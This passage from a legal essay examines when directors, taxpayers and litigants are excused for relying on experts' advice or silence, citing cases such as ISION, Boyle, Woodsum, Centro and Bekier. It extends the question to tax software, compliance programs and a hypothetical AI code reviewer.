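The German Federal Court of Justice set out a stricter version in its ISION judgment of 2011. ISION was an internet company that had issued new shares in return for something German law did not accept as payment. After it became insolvent, its administrator sued a member of the management board, which runs a German company, and a member of the supervisory board, which oversees it. The company had used a law firm for the share issue, so the court had to decide whether the firm's involvement excused them.

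The court held that a board member is not excused merely because he asked someone he considered knowledgeable. If he lacks the expertise to judge the law himself, he must give a full account of the company's situation and the necessary documents to an independent adviser who is professionally qualified to answer that particular question. He must then carefully check whether the answer is plausible. German law requires him to prove all this. The court added that a supervisory board member with professional expertise in the subject must meet a higher standard, so a lawyer on the board cannot plead a layman's ignorance of the law.

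In a 2015 judgment, the same court explained how a board member can check the plausibility of a lawyer's advice without repeating the legal analysis. He has to consider whether the adviser had and used all the necessary information, and whether the advice answers, without contradicting itself, the questions that would occur to a person with no legal training. The court also said that an adviser is independent as long as nobody has told him, directly or indirectly, what conclusion to reach.

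The Trans Union directors would have failed this check. A layman who compared Romans's calculations with what the board needed to know could have noticed that Romans had not valued the company.

### American tax penalties: advice, but not deadlines

American taxpayers who underpay through negligence, or by a substantial amount, can owe a penalty of 20% on top of the missing tax. They escape it if they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, and relying on a professional can count. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the U.S. Tax Court set out three things that a taxpayer has to prove:

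1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

The taxpayers were doctors in New Jersey and their medical practices. The practices deducted payments into benefit plans as if they were buying ordinary life insurance for employees, when much of the money built up value for the doctors who owned the practices. The doctors said they had relied on advice, but it came largely from people who sold the insurance. The Tax Court upheld the penalties because an insurance salesman with a stake in the sale was not the kind of adviser the test required. An appeals court agreed in 2002 and warned that a taxpayer who is offered a seemingly fabulous way to avoid tax goes ahead at his own peril.

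*United States v. Boyle* (1985) limits the defence in a different way. Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's estate, hired a lawyer to handle it. He gave the lawyer all the records and contacted him several times about the tax return. The lawyer assured Boyle that he would tell him the due date and file the return in plenty of time. But the lawyer's office had left the date off its calendar and filed the return three months late. The penalty was about $17,000.

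Boyle had disclosed everything to a competent professional and honestly trusted him, yet the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the penalty. The Court accepted that people may rely on a lawyer's or accountant's advice about what the tax law means. Most taxpayers can't spot a mistake in such advice, and requiring them to seek a second opinion would defeat the purpose of asking an expert. Meeting a deadline is different, because anyone can find out when a return is due and make sure it goes in. Boyle had relied on the professional for this duty rather than for advice about the law, and the reminder he was waiting for never came.

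The decision is harsh on Boyle, who did more than many executors would. It makes sense if we assume people perform their duties more often when they can't shift the blame to someone else. It also suggests that overseers who relied on an expert have a better excuse when they miss a problem that takes expertise to see than when they miss one they could have noticed themselves.

### How the conditions compare

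The three usual conditions of disclosure, competence and reasonableness fit the German and American tax rules best. Delaware's statute doesn't mention disclosure at all.

| | Delaware, section 141(e) | Australia, section 189 | Germany, ISION | US tax penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No express condition, though hiding facts would undermine good faith | No express condition, but advice based on inadequate or false facts is unlikely to qualify | Full account of the situation and the necessary documents | Necessary and accurate information |
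| Competence | Reasonable belief in an outsider's expertise, and care in selecting him | Belief on reasonable grounds | Professional qualification for the particular question | Enough expertise to justify the reliance |
| Independence of the adviser | No express condition | No express condition | Required | Not in the three-part test, but the sellers' stake counted against the doctors |
| Reasonableness | Good faith, "not blind", reliance; no excuse for a grossly negligent failure to consider the obvious | Good faith and the director's own assessment | Careful plausibility check | Actual reliance in good faith; no excuse for a missed deadline |
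| Who must prove it | The challenger must rebut a presumption of proper reliance | The director shows that the conditions hold; the challenger must then prove the reliance unreasonable | The board member | The taxpayer |
| What it protects against | Damages for lack of care | A finding of breach of duty, which can lead to penalties, disqualification or compensation | Damages owed to the company | The penalty, but not the tax itself |

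The defences excuse people from different things, as the last row shows. The New Jersey doctors would still have owed the tax even if they had avoided the penalty. A successful German defendant pays nothing, and his company bears the loss.

### What would go wrong without each condition

A consultant can assess only what the manager shows him. If she asks whether a change is safe but doesn't mention that an outside contractor will have access to the server, his answer may be right about the change she described but useless for the one she is about to release. If that answer excused her, people who knew about a danger could protect themselves by not telling their advisers about it.

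Without a competence condition, people could be excused for relying on any favorable opinion, and they would have little reason to pay for a good one. But the condition can't be too strict, because a manager who could assess a security consultant's technical ability herself would hardly need him. In Delaware and Australia, the test is therefore whether the director reasonably believed the expert was competent, a belief she can base on his qualifications, experience and record.

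The need for independence is clearest when the adviser gains from a particular answer, like the insurance sellers in *Neonatology* or a consultant who earns a bonus if the release goes out on time. The consultant's approval is then weak evidence of safety, because he would probably have given it anyway. But as Horsey points out, insiders who know a business can often gather the relevant information better than outsiders. A rule that accepted only outside advice would push directors towards people who knew less about the company. This may be why Delaware lets directors rely on their own officers and employees, and why the German court accepted an adviser who was free to reach his own conclusion.

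The reasonableness requirement covers advice with errors that the listener could notice. An expert may answer a different question, attach a condition that nobody has met, or assume something that the listener knows to be untrue. The expert often can't discover these mistakes because they concern the listener's situation. If the listener could ignore them too, each would be leaving the check to the other. Requiring the listener to repeat the expert's analysis would go too far, for the reason given in *Boyle*. The German plausibility check is a sensible compromise because a person without the expertise can do it.

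Finally, the manager must have relied on the advice. If she had made up her mind before the consultant's email arrived, the email didn't affect what she did, and she can't excuse herself by saying she trusted it.

### Does the doctrine reward buying opinions?

The basic case for the doctrine is that nobody can run a large organisation alone. Uebler, in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010), argues that directors can't know enough to deal with every issue that reaches them, and that they should not be liable when a qualified expert's advice later turns out to be flawed. A director who was liable for every such mistake would have to either refuse to decide or redo the expert's work, which they would do badly.

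She might also refuse to serve. According to an article republished by the Shareholder Forum (2014), directors accept the risks of the job because they believe that conscientiously trying to do the right thing will protect them, a belief that depends on being able to rely on others. Uebler quotes a Delaware judge who explained in 1996 that even a small risk of liability can have a large effect, because a director typically receives a tiny share of the gains from a good decision but could owe the whole loss from a bad one.

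For example, a project might have a 60% chance of earning the company $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $50 million, so its expected value is $40 million. A director who owns 0.01% of the shares can expect to gain $4,000 from it. If there is even a 1% chance that a court would make her pay for the whole loss after a failure, her expected liability is $200,000. She would therefore vote against a project that is clearly good for the shareholders. The judge was defending Delaware courts' general leniency towards business decisions, but the argument also applies to reliance on experts.

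The doctrine also encourages people to take advice. If an expert's approval gave no protection, a director who suspected a problem might prefer not to ask, since a written warning would only make her position worse. Because the doctrine protects her only if she consults a competent expert and discloses the facts, she has a reason to do both.

Critics can reply that it gives her a reason to buy an opinion. Suppose honest experts would each wrongly approve a dangerous plan 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A director who consults one of them has a 20% chance of getting a mistaken approval. If she is willing to consult five and needs only one to approve, her chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The letter she keeps looks the same in both cases. She may not need to consult several experts if her usual adviser knows that clients who hear "no" tend not to come back.

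Rokas argues in his CLS Blue Sky Blog post that directors who accept only favourable advice do not act in good faith. The German rule excludes an adviser who was told what to conclude. An obviously faulty opinion fails a plausibility check however much it cost, and after *Neonatology*, an opinion that promises remarkable savings is a reason for doubt.

Delaware's Court of Chancery has gone further by denying the defence to directors with a personal interest in a transaction. Uebler suspects that the court wants to avoid protecting people who profited from an unfair deal. He objects that the statute contains no such limit, and that the court's approach punishes honest directors for their experts' mistakes. He would also protect interested directors who relied on experts reasonably and in good faith. He has a good argument about the statute's wording, but the court's caution is easier to defend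 as policy, because directors who stand to gain from a deal have the strongest motive to find an expert who will approve it.

These safeguards work only if someone can find out what happened between the director and her advisers, so it matters who has the burden of proof. In Delaware, shareholders who sue on the company's behalf generally have to allege specific facts before the case can reach discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. They can ask to inspect some company records earlier, but those may not mention four experts who declined to approve the plan. Under the German and American tax rules, the person who took the advice has to show whom she asked and what she told him. That makes it harder to use a bought opinion as an excuse, but an honest person who kept no record of what she asked may also lose.

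## Does an expert's silence count as advice?

In the examples so far, the consultant told the release manager that the change was safe. Suppose instead that he reads the change and says nothing, and she takes his silence as approval. If the change then leaks customers' data, she could argue that his silence was itself advice. Or she could argue that it was his job to speak up and that she could reasonably trust him to do it. Courts have tended to reject the first argument, but they sometimes accept the second.

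### An omission that nobody explained

Writing for the U.S. Tax Court in *Woodsum v. Comm'r* (2011), Gustafson rejected the first argument. Stephen Woodsum, the founding managing director of a private equity firm, and his wife, Anne Lovett, had an income of almost $33 million in 2006. About $3.4 million of it came from a swap, a contract under which Deutsche Bank paid them according to the performance of an investment fund. Woodsum ended the contract about two years early because he thought the fund was doing badly. The bank reported the payment on a standard form to the couple and to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

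The couple hired a tax firm that specialised in clients like them. An accountant with more than 20 years' experience prepared the return, and a lawyer who had advised Woodsum on the swap reviewed it. The couple gave the firm more than 160 forms reporting their income, including the one for the $3.4 million, which the firm scanned into its records. The finished 115-page return included about $60,000 of interest from Deutsche Bank but left out the $3.4 million. On the day the return was due, the lawyer turned the pages with Woodsum and discussed various items. Woodsum did not compare the return with the forms, and the couple signed it the same day.

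The IRS did compare them. It demanded another $521,473 in tax, which the couple paid, and a 20% penalty of $104,295, which they contested.

Gustafson held that the three-part test from *Neonatology* did not help the couple, because they had not received any advice. They had seemed to meet the test, since the IRS agreed that the firm was competent, that they had given it the form and that they had relied on it to prepare the return. But the tax regulations define advice as a communication that sets out another person's analysis or conclusion, and nobody had shown that the firm considered the payment and concluded that it wasn't taxable. The couple had asked the firm to include everything on the forms, so when it left the payment out, it failed to follow their instructions rather than advising them. Gustafson compared the omission to the missed deadline in *Boyle*, because Woodsum needed no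 special training to know that the payment belonged on the return.

As a fallback, the couple argued that an isolated copying error can be a reasonable cause for underpaying. The argument failed because nobody had proved that this was a copying error. The two sides had submitted the case on agreed facts, and the couple never called the accountant to explain what had happened.

Gustafson added that even an innocent slip by the accountant would not have excused them, because taxpayers have a duty to read their return and make sure it includes all their income. The missing payment was about a tenth of the couple's income and would have been the third largest item in its part of the return. At two minutes per form, checking all 160 would have taken five to six hours, and checking the ten largest would have taken 20 minutes. Gustafson thought that reviewing just the major items should have revealed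 the omission.

The judge did not require taxpayers to repeat their preparer's work. He assumed, without ruling on the point, that the defence may be available to someone who makes a reasonable effort to check that a return includes all their income but still misses an omission. This fits an earlier case that he distinguished, *Thrane v. Commissioner*, in which the taxpayer escaped a penalty for an error that appeared only on a worksheet and that he could have found only by tracing the figures in detail. Woodsum would have had a much better argument if he had matched the major items and missed a $3,000 dividend.

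Later judges have kept the distinction between judgment and clerical work. Cole (2023), in *Your Advice is Sought*, describes how the Tax Court applied it in *Patacsil* to different parts of the same taxpayers' returns. The court upheld the penalty on their business expenses because their accountant had copied those from figures they gave him, which was not advice. But it excused them for following his decision on how to treat losses carried forward from other years, a subject it called "tax-law arcana".

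The duty to review can also be harsh. The introduction to Cole's article is by a lawyer who had just lost *Mulu v. Commissioner*. In that case, a client signed a tax return without reading it. The return gave the wrong job title, which the client could have corrected, and made wrong claims for depreciation and expenses, which the lawyer says the client could not have understood. Only the claims affected the tax, but the court gave weight to the job title. One can defend this because a preparer who gets a client's job wrong may have got other things wrong too, so the wrong title was a warning to anyone who read the return. But it isn't obvious that noticing it would have led the client to the errors that affected the tax.

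### Debts that the directors already knew about

The directors of Centro, an Australian group that owned shopping centres, had stronger grounds for relying on silence than Woodsum did. In September 2007 they approved annual accounts for the group's two listed businesses. The accounts of Centro Properties reported A$1.1 billion of debt due within a year, when the company had A$2.6 billion. The accounts also did not disclose that the company had recently guaranteed about US$1.75 billion of an associated company's short-term debts. The accounts of Centro Retail reported no debt due within a year, when the company had A$598 million. Investors need these figures because a company that can't repay or refinance its short-term debt may fail.

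Nobody told Centro Properties' directors that a new accounting standard required companies to list a debt as short-term unless they had an unconditional right to put off repaying it for at least 12 months. Managers gave the directors a paper on the accounting issues that needed their attention, but it did not mention the classification of debt. The auditor, PwC, cleared the accounts and raised no concerns, even in meetings without the managers. The preliminary accounts in August had listed all of the company's debt as long-term. The final version moved A$1.1 billion of it to short-term, but neither management nor PwC told the board that there had been an error. Witnesses from both later accepted that they should have.

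In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey*, Middleton (2011) found that all the directors had breached their duty of care, even though they were honest and had competent accountants whose job was to find this kind of mistake and who had regular chances to report it.

His main reason was that they already had the information they needed. They knew about the debts and guarantees from earlier board papers, and a note in the accounts explained the new rule for classifying debts in words that even the directors' own expert witness found plain. A director who compared the accounts with what he knew would have seen an apparent error and could have asked the managers about it, even without knowing the right answer.

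Middleton accepted that directors can delegate bookkeeping and need not check every figure, but approving the accounts was the board's own job. ASIC, the Australian corporate regulator, had described the board as the "final filter", and he agreed that it should have acted as one. All the directors had relied entirely on the managers and advisers, so having several directors added little protection.

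The directors replied that this was unrealistic. Their expert, an auditor with more than 40 years' experience, said that non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not run the company, rarely catch accounting errors. Preparing the accounts had involved more than 3,000 pages. Some of the evidence about Centro Retail's debts was on two pages of a board pack of more than 1,180 pages. Middleton was not persuaded, partly because a board can control how much material it receives.

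A year earlier, a New Zealand judge had been more lenient about a similar mistake. The directors of Feltex, a carpet company, approved accounts that wrongly listed a bank debt as long-term under the same kind of new standard. They had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to guide them through the change, but their advisers were still applying the old rules. The judge held that the directors could rely on specialists and called it "utterly unrealistic" to expect them to have done the work themselves.

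Middleton distinguished the cases by what each regulator had asked of directors. The New Zealand regulator wanted directors to study the accounting standards and judge for themselves whether the accounts complied. ASIC wanted directors only to compare the accounts with facts they knew. The distinction is sensible in principle but weak on these facts, since Feltex's directors presumably knew about their own company's bank loan.

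### An excuse that the court could have granted

Australian law lets a court relieve someone of liability for a breach if they acted honestly and "ought fairly to be excused". The Centro directors asked for this relief. Middleton (2011), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)*, explained that such relief excuses the person without removing the breach. He accepted that the directors had acted honestly and properly used a range of professional advisers, and that many circumstances suggested they could otherwise fairly be excused. He refused relief because the breaches were serious and he wanted to deter other directors.

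ASIC had asked him to fine each of the six non-executive directors between A$30,000 and A$60,000 and ban them from managing companies for six to 18 months. It wanted fines of A$100,000 and three-year bans for the chief executive, Andrew Scott, and the chief financial officer, Romano Nenna. He imposed much lighter penalties. According to Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)*, Scott had to pay A$30,000 and Nenna received a two-year ban. The non-executive directors received only formal declarations that they had broken the law and orders to pay a share of the costs.

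Relying on others' silence therefore seems to have counted in mitigation for the non-executive directors, although it did not excuse them. The declarations still mattered because the directors depended on their professional reputations. Centro's two businesses had also spent more than A$22 million on litigation and the regulator's investigation by March 2011.

### Trusting managers to raise problems

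Directors have had more success relying on an expert's silence when it concerned something they did not know. The main Australian case involves AWA, an electronics company that lost almost A$50 million trading foreign currency in the 1980s. Its auditor, Daniels, told managers about serious weaknesses in the records and controls but did not tell the board. When AWA sued Daniels, Daniels argued that the directors were also to blame.

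The trial judge, Rogers, rejected this argument as it applied to the non-executive directors. In a passage that Middleton quotes, Rogers said that directors can rely on managers to go carefully through the company's financial information and bring to the board anything that needs its attention. He thought reliance would be unreasonable only if the warning signs were so plain that nobody with any prudence would have relied on the managers.

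On appeal, in *Daniels v Anderson* (1995), the majority agreed that the non-executive directors were not liable but thought Rogers had set too low a standard. His test would have protected a director who missed any danger that wasn't glaring. Later courts have asked what a director taking ordinary care would have known, and they expect closer attention when a transaction is riskier.

*ASIC v Bekier* (2026) is an example of managers knowing about a problem and keeping it from the board. Star Entertainment, an Australian casino company, did business with junket operators, who bring wealthy gamblers to casinos and can create a serious risk of money laundering. According to *Directors' duties* (Wilson, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2026), the court found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the company secretary, Paula Martin, had failed to make sure the board knew about these risks and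 had given misleading information to Star's bank.

The judge, Michael Lee, cleared all seven non-executive directors, mainly because they could rely on managers to bring significant matters to them. As Wilson and colleagues summarise his reasoning, non-executive directors may trust managers to report problems in the company's operations unless there is reason to doubt that the managers are honest, trustworthy or competent. The official summary of the judgment, reprinted in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (2026), adds that a court should not blame a director for failing to do what a reasonable person would have done with information the director did not have.

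Ignorance can't always be a defence, though, or directors would do best to learn as little as possible. According to the same summary, they must put themselves in a position to monitor the managers, and they can't plead that they had too much to read. LSJ (2026), a legal journal, reports that the non-executive directors narrowly avoided liability and that Lee sharply criticised them for insufficient scrutiny. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) records that the regulator will not appeal the decision to clear them.

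The court imposed heavy penalties on the people who stayed silent. According to Clayton Utz's *ASIC v Bekier*, it fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years, while Martin received a A$400,000 fine and a seven-year ban. *Star Entertainment Group*, from the directors' institute AICD, quotes Lee's remark in the penalty judgment that governance often fails because "the watchman sees the sword coming and does not blow the trumpet". Relying on someone to give warning is easier to excuse when that person faces consequences for staying silent.

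### Negative assurance

When accountants have noticed no problems, they have a standard way of saying so instead of staying silent. When a company sells bonds to the public, the banks that handle the sale usually ask its accountants for a comfort letter. The letter often covers quarterly accounts that the accountants have reviewed but not audited. They describe what they did and state that nothing came to their attention that caused them to believe the figures needed material changes. This statement, called negative assurance, is weaker than an audit opinion, in which the accountants say that the accounts give a fair picture of the company.

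American auditing standards limit when accountants can give negative assurance. Accountants must first carry out a review, which consists mostly of questioning managers and looking for odd patterns in the figures, with little testing of the underlying records. They can't give negative assurance about changes since the last period they audited or reviewed if that period ended 135 or more days ago. They also warn the banks that their procedures would not necessarily reveal significant problems, and they decline to say whether the procedures are sufficient for the banks' purposes.

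A comfort letter is therefore far more useful than bare silence, because the bank knows what somebody checked, how, and up to what date. But the letter doesn't include a miss rate, so the bank still can't calculate the remaining risk.

The banks want these letters partly to protect themselves. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the banks if the document offering the bonds contained a material falsehood. The banks are not liable if they prove due diligence. For parts of the document that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, they need to show only that they did not believe, and had no reasonable ground to believe, that the statements were false. For everything else, they must show that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe that the statements were true.

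The difference became expensive after WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, collapsed in 2002. Its managers had hidden billions of dollars of costs. Banks had sold about $17 billion of its bonds in 2000 and 2001. For those sales, WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given the banks comfort letters on the company's unaudited quarterly accounts. When investors sued, the banks argued that the letters entitled them to the easier test.

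Judge Denise Cote disagreed in *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004). She held that accountants who report that a limited review turned up nothing have not certified the figures as experts. The banks could use the accountants' letters as evidence that they had investigated, but the letters could not replace the investigation. This seems right, because the accountants had declined to say that their procedures were enough. If the letters had been sufficient, nobody would have had to examine the quarterly accounts thoroughly before investors bought the bonds.

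Cote also held that the banks could not rely blindly on the audited accounts. WorldCom reported spending a much smaller share of its revenue on using other companies' networks than its competitors AT&T and Sprint did. She thought a jury could treat this as a red flag that should have led the banks to ask questions, even though the auditor had raised no objection. The banks settled before a jury decided the question, and JPMorgan Chase alone paid $2 billion.

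### What makes silence safe to rely on

To argue that the consultant's silence was advice, the release manager needs to show that he made a judgment. For example, he may have noticed that the change gives an outside contractor access to the server and decided that this was harmless and not worth mentioning. She could call him as a witness to prove it, as Woodsum could have called his accountant. If he skimmed past that part, he formed no judgment for her to rely on.

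If she argues that she trusted him to speak up, she doesn't need to prove that he had concluded all was well. Star's directors couldn't have proved that about the executives. But she does need to show that he had a duty to speak. She has good reason to infer something from his silence if her company pays him to read every change and report security flaws before release, but very little reason if she merely copied him into an email.

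His duty is also limited to his task. A consultant she hired to check the encryption has no reason to comment on the database, and she would be wrong to treat his silence as covering both. A written description of the task makes this mistake less likely, which is one advantage of a comfort letter.

But a duty to speak and a defined task are not enough. Centro's managers and auditor had both, and the directors still lost. The most important difference from the Star case is what the directors knew. Centro's directors knew about the debts, and Woodsum had ended the swap himself. Star's non-executive directors did not have the crucial information, and the error in *Thrane* was buried in a worksheet. So if the release manager gave the contractor access herself last week, she will struggle to blame the consultant for not mentioning it. If the flaw is in an encryption routine that only a specialist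 could assess, she has a much better excuse.

One difficulty with this test is hindsight, because an omission can look obvious once someone has pointed it out. Every page of Woodsum's return may have looked fine, since the problem was a missing line. Reading more carefully doesn't necessarily reveal an omission, because the reader needs something to compare the document with, such as the 160 forms or the earlier board papers. Middleton made a similar point about Centro, that a director who had read the accounts line by line would still have fallen short if he had not applied what he knew about the company.

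## Has the law ever excused reliance on a machine's silence?

Suppose the release manager's company replaces the human consultant with a program. She can still argue that she trusted it to raise problems, but she can't call it as a witness, and it has no duty to speak. Courts and legislatures dealt with versions of this problem before AI reviewers existed, in matters involving tax software, document screening and self-driving cars. They have sometimes excused people, mostly when the person had made a real effort herself or when the law had already allowed her to stop watching.

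### An error that the tax program did not catch

Kurt Olsen, a patent lawyer at the US Department of Energy, prepared the 2007 tax return for himself and his wife. His wife had received interest from a trust that year, along with a Schedule K-1, a form listing the income a beneficiary must report. The couple had never seen one, so Olsen upgraded to a more sophisticated version of his tax program. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake copying the rest, and the interest did not appear on the return. He reviewed the return and ran the program's verification features but did not find the error. The IRS demanded $9,297 in tax and a penalty of $1,859.

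In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the US Tax Court cancelled the penalty. The judge said the most important factor was how much effort Olsen made to work out the right tax. He had upgraded the program because the form was unfamiliar, made one isolated slip and checked his work, so he "did not bury his head in the sand". The judge tied the decision to the case's "unique facts", and the opinion is not a precedent because Olsen had used a simplified procedure for small cases.

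The program's silence was only part of Olsen's defence. The verification features could not check the return against the paper form, so a clean result did not show that the two matched. Running them helped Olsen mainly as evidence that he had tried to get the return right.

Candice and Randall Busch paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest. They said their tax program did not accept cents, so when Candice typed in the figure, it recorded a deduction of $2,120,125. That reduced their taxable income to zero and got them a refund of all the tax withheld from their wages. In *Candice L. Busch et al. v. Commissioner* (2022), another decision without value as precedent, the US Tax Court judge accepted that people make honest mistakes and may not fully understand a program's limitations. The couple saw the entry as their mistake, but he thought their real mistake was not reviewing the return, where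 the deduction stuck out "like a sore thumb". He found that even a quick glance would probably have caught it, and he upheld the penalty.

The standard objection to blaming software comes from the US Tax Court's *Michael G. Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000). Bunney had left out a $64,054 gain on his home, deducted $11,000 for buying a horse and claimed some deductions twice. He argued that the return was complicated and that he had used a tax program. The court replied that such a program "is only as good as the information one inputs into it" and upheld the penalty on those items. It did not penalise him for a separate mistake about how to tax a retirement account after a divorce, because no court had settled that question and his position had a reasonable basis.

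Procedurally Taxing, a blog on tax procedure, concludes from *Busch* that taxpayers generally do better when they blame software for getting the tax treatment wrong than when they blame it for a clerical error that any reader could notice. This matches how the courts treat human preparers, but it doesn't explain *Olsen*, where the error was clerical. Olsen seems to have won because he had looked for errors. In *Hopson v. Comm'r*, by contrast, the US Tax Court did not excuse a taxpayer who had used tax software for almost 20 years and filed whatever it produced without reading it.

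### Was *Olsen* too generous?

Marr (2013), in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, argues that the court should have upheld Olsen's penalty. Olsen made the error himself, so his case was a poor one for approving a defence based on faulty software. The court had also rejected several similar pleas in the two years before. In Marr's view, Olsen, a highly educated lawyer with an unfamiliar form, should have asked a tax professional or consulted the IRS website, and should have noticed that the interest was missing. Marr also fears that the decision would encourage many more taxpayers to blame their software.

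Marr is right that Olsen made the error, but that arguably helps Olsen. Under a Treasury regulation, *26 CFR § 1.6664–4* (2014), an isolated copying error "generally is not inconsistent with reasonable cause and good faith". The judge relied on that rule and did not need a special defence for software users. Marr accepts that the opinion seems to rest entirely on the ordinary good-faith exception.

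The earlier cases also differed in that the taxpayers had misunderstood the law or ignored a duty they knew about, which is harder to excuse than a single copying error. In *Lam*, the US Tax Court found that a couple had acted in good faith but upheld the penalty because they had repeatedly confused capital losses with ordinary expenses and had not looked for help. In another case, the taxpayer knew that he owed self-employment tax and should have seen that his return did not include it. The court was not noticeably more lenient in later cases, including the Busches'.

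The missing interest is a better reason to doubt the decision. If most of the $9,297 was tax on it at rates of 25% to 35%, the interest was roughly $27,000 to $37,000. Olsen could have found the error in a minute by comparing the form with the return. Stephen Woodsum lost his case the same year partly because he had made no such comparison. *Olsen* is therefore lenient, and basing a general rule on it would be risky. But it shows that a court may excuse someone who made a genuine check and still missed the error.

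In *The TurboTax Defense*, Mock and Shurtz (2014) propose that the Treasury specify in detail when taxpayers can rely on software. That would bring an uncertain excuse closer to a safe harbour. Taxpayers would also know before filing how much they have to check, which Olsen and the Busches learned only afterwards.

### A program that failed to prompt

In 2025, the Tax Court decided a case closer to the release manager's situation. Dealers Auto Auction, a car auction house in Phoenix, had to report every cash payment above $10,000 on a Form 8300. It failed to file some of these forms in 2014 and then bought a program called AuctionMaster, which could track cash payments and prompt staff for the information the form required. In 2016, the program generated 116 forms. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner*, the IRS found that the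 company should have filed another 266, about 70% of the total required. The penalties came to $118,140.

The company said the software had malfunctioned by failing to notify it that the forms were due. The IRS replied that relying on software could never be a reasonable cause. The court rejected what it called a "blanket assertion", as Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) recounts. It held that a malfunction could count as an event beyond the company's control if the company had used the software correctly.

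The IRS also cited *Boyle*, in which the Supreme Court refused to excuse an executor whose lawyer had missed a filing deadline. The Tax Court distinguished that case because Dealers Auto claimed that nobody had told it the duty to file had arisen, not that it had handed that duty to someone else. The court thought this was more like receiving bad advice about whether a form was necessary. On this reasoning, a manager who says "I was ready to act and the AI gave me no reason to" may have a better argument than one who says "I left the decision to the AI", who is in Boyle's position.

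Dealers Auto still lost, because it could not prove that the software had failed. It had no evidence about how it had installed the program, whether it had trained its staff or whether they had entered the payments accurately. The program's supplier had told it about improvements to the relevant feature, but not about any defect. The company had also missed a warning sign when the number of these forms it recorded fell from 212 in 2014 to 116 in 2016, and it could not explain why the fall had seemed reasonable. Ling reports in *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures* that the company had assumed the software worked because it was "generating some information returns".

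This is the same mistake as trusting an AI reviewer because its comments are sensible. No single missing form would have looked odd, since most car buyers presumably don't pay more than $10,000 in cash. The problem was visible only in the total. Similarly, a release manager may have no reason to doubt the tool's silence about any particular change, but should worry if the number of changes it flags falls from 70 a month to 35 while the company releases just as much code.

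RAC for Women, a New York company, had to estimate its tax when it asked for more time to file its 2001 state return. It could have used the previous year's figure of $225, but its software did not check the earlier return and entered $100 by default, which the company was able to prove. The estimate was too low, so the extension was invalid and the company owed $1,513.05 in penalties. The state's Division of Tax Appeals cancelled all but $154 of them, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The company had a clean record, and it pointed out that no sensible business would risk penalties of that size to put off paying $125.

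That is the clearest example here of a tribunal excusing someone because a program did not check the relevant information. The decision was lenient, since the company could easily have found the $225 itself. But the stakes were small, and everyone could see exactly how the error had happened. It may be much harder to work out how an AI reviewer missed something.

Two recent cases in California show how similar a program's words and its silence can look to the user. In each, a woman had received large gifts from family abroad, which recipients must report on a Form 3520, and had filed her tax returns with TurboTax. Jiaxing Huang says that the program told her "you don't report anything" if she was the one who received the money. In *Huang v. United States of America* (2025), she argued that her reliance passed the *Neonatology* test, with TurboTax as the competent professional. The judge,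 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, did not decide whether a program could be such a professional, but he cited *Olsen* and let her claim proceed because he thought it was too early to dismiss it.

Jinming Zhang received $287,108 in wedding gifts, but her return didn't include the form. She filed it late, after learning about it herself. The IRS charged her $71,777 and later reduced this to $57,422. The judge in *Zhang v. IRS* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) dismissed the arguments that the IRS had challenged, but the IRS conceded that her claim of reasonable cause should go ahead. She says she didn't know about the form, and she can't point to any sentence that misled her. Her master's degree in accounting may hurt her case, because courts consider a taxpayer's education and experience. Neither ruling decides whether the women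 should be excused.

Huang's argument may not work for people who consult a chatbot. According to Wood's *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause* (2026), the IRS's Taxpayer Advocate Service has warned that relying on AI tax advice is unlikely to be reasonable unless a tax professional has vetted it.

### Screening documents with software

One American rule comes close to approving reliance on a program's silence. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over thousands of documents but can withhold privileged ones, such as confidential letters to its lawyers. A side that hands over a privileged document by mistake may lose the right to keep it confidential. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), which Congress enacted in 2008, preserves the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent and the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error.

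Under the explanatory note to the rule, a party that screens its documents with "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" may, depending on the circumstances, have taken reasonable steps. The software flags documents that look privileged, and the party hands over many of the others without a lawyer reading each one. If one of those turns out to be privileged, the party can cite the screening in its defense. The party doesn't have to review everything again afterwards, but it must follow up on any obvious sign that it has disclosed something by mistake.

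The word "may" matters, as *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008) shows. A federal court in Maryland decided the case a few months before Congress enacted the rule, but it applied a similar test of reasonable precautions. The defendants had screened their files with about 70 keywords and handed over 165 documents that they later said were privileged. They couldn't show how they had chosen the keywords, or that they had tested the search by sampling the documents it didn't flag. The judge held that they had lost the privilege.

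Sampling of this kind takes little time. Suppose a party has 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are privileged, and its software never flags an ordinary document by mistake. If the software catches 95% of the privileged ones, it leaves 100 among 98,100 unflagged documents, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged documents will contain about one. If it catches only half, a sample of the same size will contain about ten. A lawyer could read 1,000 documents in a few days and learn whether the software's silence was reliable, so a party that skips this step has a weak claim to have acted reasonably.

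Rule 502(d) works as a safe harbour, so it offers more certainty than 502(b), which is more like an excuse that a court assesses afterwards. Under 502(d), a judge can order that disclosures in the case will not waive the privilege. Such an order can protect a party without later argument about how carefully it screened.

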